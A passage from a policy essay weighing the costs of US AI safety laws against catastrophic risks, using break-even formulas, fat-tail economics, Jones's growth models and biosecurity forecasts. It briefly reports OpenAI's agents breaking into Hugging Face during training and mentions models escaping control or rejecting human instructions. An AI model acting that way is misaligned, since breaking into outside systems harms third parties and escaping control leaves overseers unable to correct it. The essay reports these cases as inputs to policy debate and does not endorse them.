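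Accelerationists have a good answer to part of this. OpenAI's managers, not the agents, halted the training, and they did so for safety, so one could blame the 25 lost days on caution and add them to the case against safety rules. Whether that is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI could have kept training in an environment that its agents had shown to be insecure, but another break-in, perhaps at a hospital or a bank, might have delayed it by far more than two weeks. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again, and it presumably doesn't regard the time as wasted.

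The comparison also covers only what has happened so far, and the state laws are new. The worst case estimated earlier for New York's paperwork was a single delay of seven weeks, nearly twice as long as both pauses combined.

The 25 days are limited evidence, mainly because a law and an accident affect the national lead differently. A pause at OpenAI leaves Anthropic and Google free to stay ahead of China, while a statutory delay would apply to all three and shorten the national lead directly. A law that delayed every leading American model by a week could therefore do more damage than everything OpenAI lost in 2026. An accident severe enough to make Congress stop every laboratory would have the same effect, and the stoppage could last much longer than a week.

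## Does the reply treat rare catastrophes as negligible?

The incidents of 2026 did little direct harm, so they are a poor guide to an accident that kills thousands of people. Most people who make the regulation reply have publicly acknowledged the risk of such an accident, although safety advocates often accuse accelerationists of treating it as zero. They usually argue that new safety laws would still be a mistake. Their reasons fall into five groups, only one of which depends on catastrophe being too unlikely to matter.

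### What accelerationists say about catastrophe

Trump has come closest to dismissing the danger outright. In September 2026 he called AI executives' requests for federal regulation a "hoax", according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*, and The Tribune quotes him describing a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He may have been talking more about politics than about the likelihood of disaster. Egan and colleagues record that when he launched his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said the technology brought potential "for peril as well as for progress" and that he wanted rules as long as they were smart.

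On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, Sacks asked whether AI could grow beyond human control or cause widespread job loss, and called these "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought people had "hyped up" the concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker. He gave no probability. By September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, his argument had changed. "I think these risks can be managed, and I do not want to stop," he told CBS News. In a clip that circulated that December, he also worried that a laboratory might train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called a "recipe for Frankenstein".

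His demand for evidence raises the question of what counts as evidence for an event that has never happened. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned in the month he vetoed SB 1047, accept that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm. They argue that evidence should include modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. Engineers judge new bridges this way, and it seems right for AI too, although a simulation of a disaster depends much more on its assumptions than a test of steel does.

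A second group accepts the danger but doubts that these laws would reduce it. Rinehart calls the aim of New York's bill admirable but places the real risk in "the accessibility of dangerous precursor materials, not the AI systems themselves". He cites two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that even a model made "safe" is easy to use for malicious purposes. Because Rinehart disputes what the law would achieve, he could be right even if biological attacks were quite likely.

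Others trust companies and courts to deal with the risk. Sacks told a Politico event that developers would be "liable" if problems arose and that the country needed no new regulation. Dickinson, the law professor who would rely on contract, fraud and injury law, writes that the "larger danger" lies in "what we might do in response" to a technology (Dickinson). There is some evidence for trusting companies. Freedom Bunker reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that worries about security and alignment had led Anthropic to put off its next training run for six weeks or more. But he did so in an essay calling for mandatory testing and government power to block training runs and releases, so he evidently doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. Liability in court also works least well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

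The fourth position is that losing to China would be the worse catastrophe. Trump's version was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Cruz also called a Chinese victory catastrophic. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a critic's summary of the May 2025 podcast, reports that the hosts agreed several times that AI poses an existential risk. One speaker put the chance that China wins the race at 30 percent and the existential risk lower. This is a rare case of someone on the accelerationist side comparing the two probabilities. The critic found this position reasonable but replied that one outcome is much worse than the other. A 5 percent chance of extinction is a larger expected loss than a 30 percent chance of falling behind China, unless falling behind would be at least a sixth as bad as extinction.

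Finally, delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Vance warned in Paris against "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Suppose AI eventually prevents 1 percent of American deaths. About three million Americans die each year, so each month's delay in reaching that point would mean about 2,500 more deaths. Nobody knows whether AI will do this, but an accelerationist can reply that nobody knows whether it will cause catastrophes either. Someone who counts speculative deaths from AI should also count speculative lives saved.

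### The break-even test

These positions disagree about different quantities, and a short formula shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p* of happening in a given year. A safety rule costs *C* a year and reduces that probability by a share *r*. The rule saves *r* × *p* × *L* a year on average, so it is worth having if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

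The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In these terms, Rinehart's point about materials is that *r* is small, Vance's warning is that *C* is large, and Sacks's remark about missing evidence is about *p*.

The table assumes that the rule removes a tenth of the risk. The first row uses a cost of $100 million a year, or about what 35 companies would pay at $2.8 million each, the highest estimate of a year's paperwork costs under New York's draft. The second row uses the cost of a rule that keeps all of AI's economic benefits one month behind schedule. CCIA estimates that AI will raise GDP by another 0.15 percent each year, so a month's delay would cost a twelfth of that, about $4.7 billion in an average year of the coming decade. The last row uses the US Chamber's figure of $53.7 billion for Colorado-style laws in every state, treated here as a yearly cost.

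| Yearly cost of the rule | Break-even probability for a $1 billion loss | For a $100 billion loss | For a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $4.7 billion | Never pays | 47% | 4.7% |
| $53.7 billion | Never pays | Never pays | 54% |

The state laws count a disaster as catastrophic if it causes at least $1 billion in property damage. American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million when they judge safety rules, which puts the value of 100,000 lives at roughly $1 trillion.

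The first and last rows show why the argument stays unresolved. A cheap rule for a few laboratories is worth having even if the trillion-dollar disaster happens once in a thousand years, while an expensive rule for every business is worth having only if the disaster is more likely than not each year. An accelerationist therefore can't use the cost of Colorado's law to reject California's.

The last row is too favorable to Colorado's act. The act's *r* for a large epidemic or a blackout was close to zero, so the risk of these disasters could not justify it, however likely they were. Safety advocates make the reverse mistake if they cite the risk of catastrophe to defend every state AI law.

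The middle row gives the regulation reply its strongest support. A one-month delay can cost nearly 50 times as much as the paperwork. The $4.7 billion estimate is probably too high for a rule that delays only the newest models, because most businesses take much longer than a month to adopt a model after its release. It would be too low if AI adds more to the economy than CCIA assumed. Under the Goldman Sachs forecast that CCIA also cites, a month's delay would cost around $32 billion.

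### What "plausible accident" leaves out

The regulation reply compares laws with "any plausible accident", and the word "plausible" excludes a great deal. Imagine that in any given year there is a 50 percent chance of an accident costing $100 million, a 5 percent chance of one costing $1 billion and a 0.5 percent chance of one costing $100 billion. The expected loss is

$50 million + $50 million + $500 million = $600 million.

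Someone who ignores every accident with less than a 1 percent chance drops the last term and gets $100 million, a sixth of the total. Their conclusion follows from the definition, without any evidence about AI.

Some limit on which disasters to take seriously is reasonable, because anyone can invent one with enormous losses and a tiny probability. But a limit based on probability alone works badly, because any disaster looks improbable if it is described in enough detail. The chance that a particular model helps a particular group black out Houston next March is tiny, but it is part of the much higher chance that some model helps somebody seriously damage a power grid within ten years.

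Defenders of the reply can avoid treating rare catastrophes as negligible by claiming instead that the expected loss from laws is larger than the expected loss from accidents. That could well be true of some laws, but showing it requires estimates of how likely and how severe rare catastrophes are, and the reply's supporters have seldom offered any.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

Economists had this argument about climate change long before they had it about AI. Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued in 2009 that very unlikely disasters can dominate the calculation. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

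P(loss > *x*) = *k* × *x*⁻ᵃ,

where *k* is a constant. If *a* is 2, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute a tenth as much to the expected loss as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and an analyst can safely ignore the extremes. If *a* is 1, each tenfold band contributes the same amount, however large the losses get. If *a* is 0.5, each band contributes about three times as much as the one below it, so the worst cases matter most. Statisticians call a distribution in which probability falls this slowly "fat-tailed".

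Weitzman added two steps. First, an analyst who estimates the spread of outcomes from a few observations must allow for the possibility that the true spread is wider, and this alone can turn an ordinary bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution. Second, a dollar matters more to someone who has lost nearly everything. Under a common assumption in economics, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of income, so losing 90 percent of one's income makes the next dollar a hundred times as valuable. Together, the two steps gave an expected loss with no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. He accepted that an analyst has to impose some bound to get a usable answer, and that the answer then depends heavily on the bound.

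William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and society is so averse to ruin that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Unless both conditions are met, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He also objected that the theorem implies people should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does about asteroids.

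The exchange helps both sides in the AI dispute, though unequally. Accelerationists can use Nordhaus's objection against anyone who says that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction justifies any rule at all. But the objection doesn't justify ignoring extreme outcomes, since an ordinary calculation with finite numbers still includes them. Weitzman's point about ignorance also fits AI well. Airlines can estimate the risk of a crash from many past crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so the spread of possible losses is a matter of judgment.

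### Jones on growth and extinction

In his 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what risk of human extinction would be worth running for much faster economic growth. He found that the answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), people should accept as much as a one-in-three chance of extinction for the gains AI might bring. If the benefit fades faster than that, they should be very cautious.

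A simplified calculation shows why. It uses numbers from Jones's later work, in which the remaining 40 years of a typical American's life are worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each year. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. In the logarithmic case a year of life is worth 4.5 + ln *c*. When the benefit fades faster, with what economists call a risk aversion of 2, it is worth 5.5 − 1/*c*. Both formulas give 4.5 today. The largest risk worth taking for a new level of consumption is

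1 − 4.5 ÷ (value of a year at the new level).

| Gain in consumption | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic | Largest acceptable risk, fading faster |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 34% | 17% |
| Hundredfold | 51% | 18% |
| Unlimited | No ceiling below 100% | 18% |

These figures overstate the acceptable risk because the calculation assumes the riches arrive at once, whereas growth of 10 percent a year would take about 24 years to multiply income by ten. The important result is the contrast between the columns. In the last column, no amount of wealth can justify a risk above 18 percent, because a very rich person has little use for more money and still has a life to lose.

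The best argument for taking risks with AI is that it could save lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls his "surprising" earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. This strengthens Vance's case considerably, and accelerationists would do better to talk about medicine than about GDP. But Jones was comparing rapid AI development with much less of it. The laws at issue would delay AI by weeks or months at most, so they put at risk only the lives AI would have saved in that time.

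Jones's 2025 paper takes AI development for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His starting point is Covid-19, for which Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in a year to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The model then multiplies three numbers: how much the risk falls when spending rises, the size of the risk, and the value of life relative to consumption. With cautious values the ratio of safety spending to consumption is

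0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

With his baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP. Since nobody knows the right values, he ran the model ten million times with random ones, including an extinction risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The average best level was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of runs it was at least 1 percent. He put no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

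One percent of American GDP is over $300 billion a year, nearly six times the Chamber's figure for Colorado-style laws everywhere. Accelerationists should find that uncomfortable, because Jones does not oppose growth. But in 33.1 percent of the same paper's runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. In those runs, the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and the other values stay at his baseline, the best amount in the model is zero.

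Jones guessed how effective the spending would be, since no one has data on this. His baseline assumes that spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove half of the risk that people are able to remove. He also models money spent directly on reducing the risk, and a dollar that a company pays lawyers to format a disclosure probably reduces it much less.

### What forecasters estimate

The best available numbers for *p* concern epidemics. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory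 experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Tests that the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, a month before Sacks said there was no evidence for the level of concern. The score is hard to dismiss because the experts had said in advance what it would imply, though Sacks had a point, since a score on a troubleshooting test is a long way from an epidemic.

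Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, estimated the risk differently. He multiplied the number of people able to make a dangerous virus, the share who would try, the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths an epidemic would cause. He estimated that about 89,000 people are able to make such a virus today. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus like influenza, that number would grow to nearly a million. If AI also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Righetti estimates that this would mean 12,000 more deaths a year on average, a loss of about $100 billion.

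Righetti's range is very wide, from 0.15 percent to 13 percent after the change. Eleven reviewers, six experts and five forecasters, gave a lower median of 0.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped Righetti run his survey, so the rough agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks. His figures estimate what would follow if a future model crossed certain thresholds and was released without further safeguards, and he doesn't claim that AI had already crossed them.

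Put into dollars, the institute's increase of 1.2 percentage points comes to at least

1.2% × 100,000 deaths × $10 million = $12 billion a year.

Each estimate gives the share of the AI-related risk that a law would have to remove to pay for itself.

| Yearly cost of the rule | If AI adds $12 billion a year in expected loss (Forecasting Research Institute) | If it adds $100 billion (Righetti) |
|---|---|---|
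| $28 million (ten firms' paperwork) | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| $100 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| $4.7 billion (one-month delay) | 39% | 5% |
| $53.7 billion | Never pays | 54% |

On these figures, a frontier safety law that requires only paperwork is worth having even if it achieves almost nothing, but one that delays every leading model by a month has to work fairly well to justify the delay, unless Righetti's estimate is more accurate.

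However, both studies appear to count deaths anywhere in the world, whereas the costs fall mainly on Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If Congress counted only American deaths, and those deaths were proportional to population, Righetti's $100 billion would shrink to about $4 billion. The cheap law would still need to remove only 2 or 3 percent of the risk, but the one-month delay could never pay for itself through this risk alone. American agencies often do count only domestic benefits, so an accelerationist can fairly raise this objection, though the American share of deaths could be higher because an attacker might well choose an American target.

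These forecasts also cover only one kind of disaster. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, held from June to October 2022 with 89 of the institute's top forecasters and 80 experts. Both groups thought biological threats were less likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction than either AI or nuclear weapons. For AI as a whole, Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. An estimate that doubles with the wording is a poor basis for a precise calculation. AI researchers are also not trained forecasters, and some people who believe the technology is very powerful may overestimate its dangers along with its benefits. Still, an accelerationist who thinks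 the true number is nearly zero has to explain why many people who build these systems disagree.

### How much a law reduces the risk

The forecasts make *p* less mysterious than it was, and leave *r* as the weakest number in the case for safety laws. The one estimate in these studies comes from a group of measures. When the institute asked experts to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate of epidemic risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also took certain precautions, which is a reduction of

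1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 68 percent.

But the precautions were much stricter than anything in the state laws. They included safeguards against users who trick a model into giving forbidden answers, a requirement that developers keep frontier models closed, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The last supports Rinehart, since it controls materials rather than AI. The experts judged the measures together, so we can't tell from the headline figures how much of the 68 percent is due to each one.

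A law that makes a company publish its safety plan must have a much smaller effect, and its supporters say something similar. To reassure people about the cost, Alex Bores wrote that his RAISE bill "will not require many changes from what the vast majority" of AI companies already do. An accelerationist can make the good argument that a law that changes so little also gives little protection. Bores answers that the law stops a company from abandoning its safety plan when a rival gets ahead. This might matter a great deal in a year when that happens and not at all in other years, which would make the law's value hard to detect.

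American rules also cover only part of the danger, because a Chinese developer may publish a model with the same abilities some months later. A purely American rule can raise *r* no higher than the share of the risk that comes from American models, plus any reduction from defenses prepared during the delay. Screening synthetic DNA orders can also reduce the risk from foreign models, because an American company can refuse a dangerous order no matter which model the customer used.

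Stricter rules would increase both the benefits and the costs. Suppose an official testing body like the one Amodei wants removed 30 percent of the added epidemic risk and delayed every release by a month. On the institute's figures, it would save $3.6 billion a year and cost up to $4.7 billion. On Righetti's, it would save $30 billion at the same cost. Both are careful estimates from the same year, yet the testing body could cost more than it saves on the first and is clearly worthwhile on the second. Neither calculation includes cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Someone can oppose the testing body on these grounds without ignoring catastrophe, by accepting the lower estimate or doubting the 30 percent.

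### The tail on the other side

So far the calculation has left out the harm that accelerationists fear most. Losing the lead could also be a rare and enormous loss, if China gained a permanent military advantage, for instance. Suppose a rule raises the yearly chance of that by *q*, and the loss would be *M*. The rule is then worth having only if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*.

By the institute's figures, the testing body lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic by 0.36 percentage points. If permanent Chinese dominance would cost $10 trillion, an increase of 0.036 percentage points (about 1 in 2,800) in its yearly chance would cancel the whole benefit, even if the body cost nothing to run. Nobody can measure a change that small, so an accelerationist who believes *M* is vast can always find a *q* large enough to win the argument. Safety advocates can do the same with extinction.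 Weitzman's reasoning can support either side if the imagined loss is big enough, and Nordhaus's objection applies to both.

The limited evidence about *q* varies by rule. For disclosure laws, *q* should be very small, because no laboratory has publicly blamed a state safety law for a delay, and copying by Chinese developers would reduce the effect of any delay on the lead. It could be larger for a testing body with a long queue. Sacks's complaint about waiting in line is an argument about *q*, and a better one than his complaint about missing evidence.

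CNAS's disaster warning also bears on *q*, but in the opposite direction. If an American catastrophe would lead Congress to shut the laboratories down while China continued, a rule that prevents the catastrophe also protects the lead. Suppose a disaster on the scale of the institute's epidemic had a one-in-ten chance of costing the United States its lead for good. Cutting the yearly risk of such a disaster by 0.36 points would then lower the chance of losing the lead by 0.036 points, exactly enough to cancel the harm in the example above. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the nuclear record that CNAS relies on is too loose to supply a real one.
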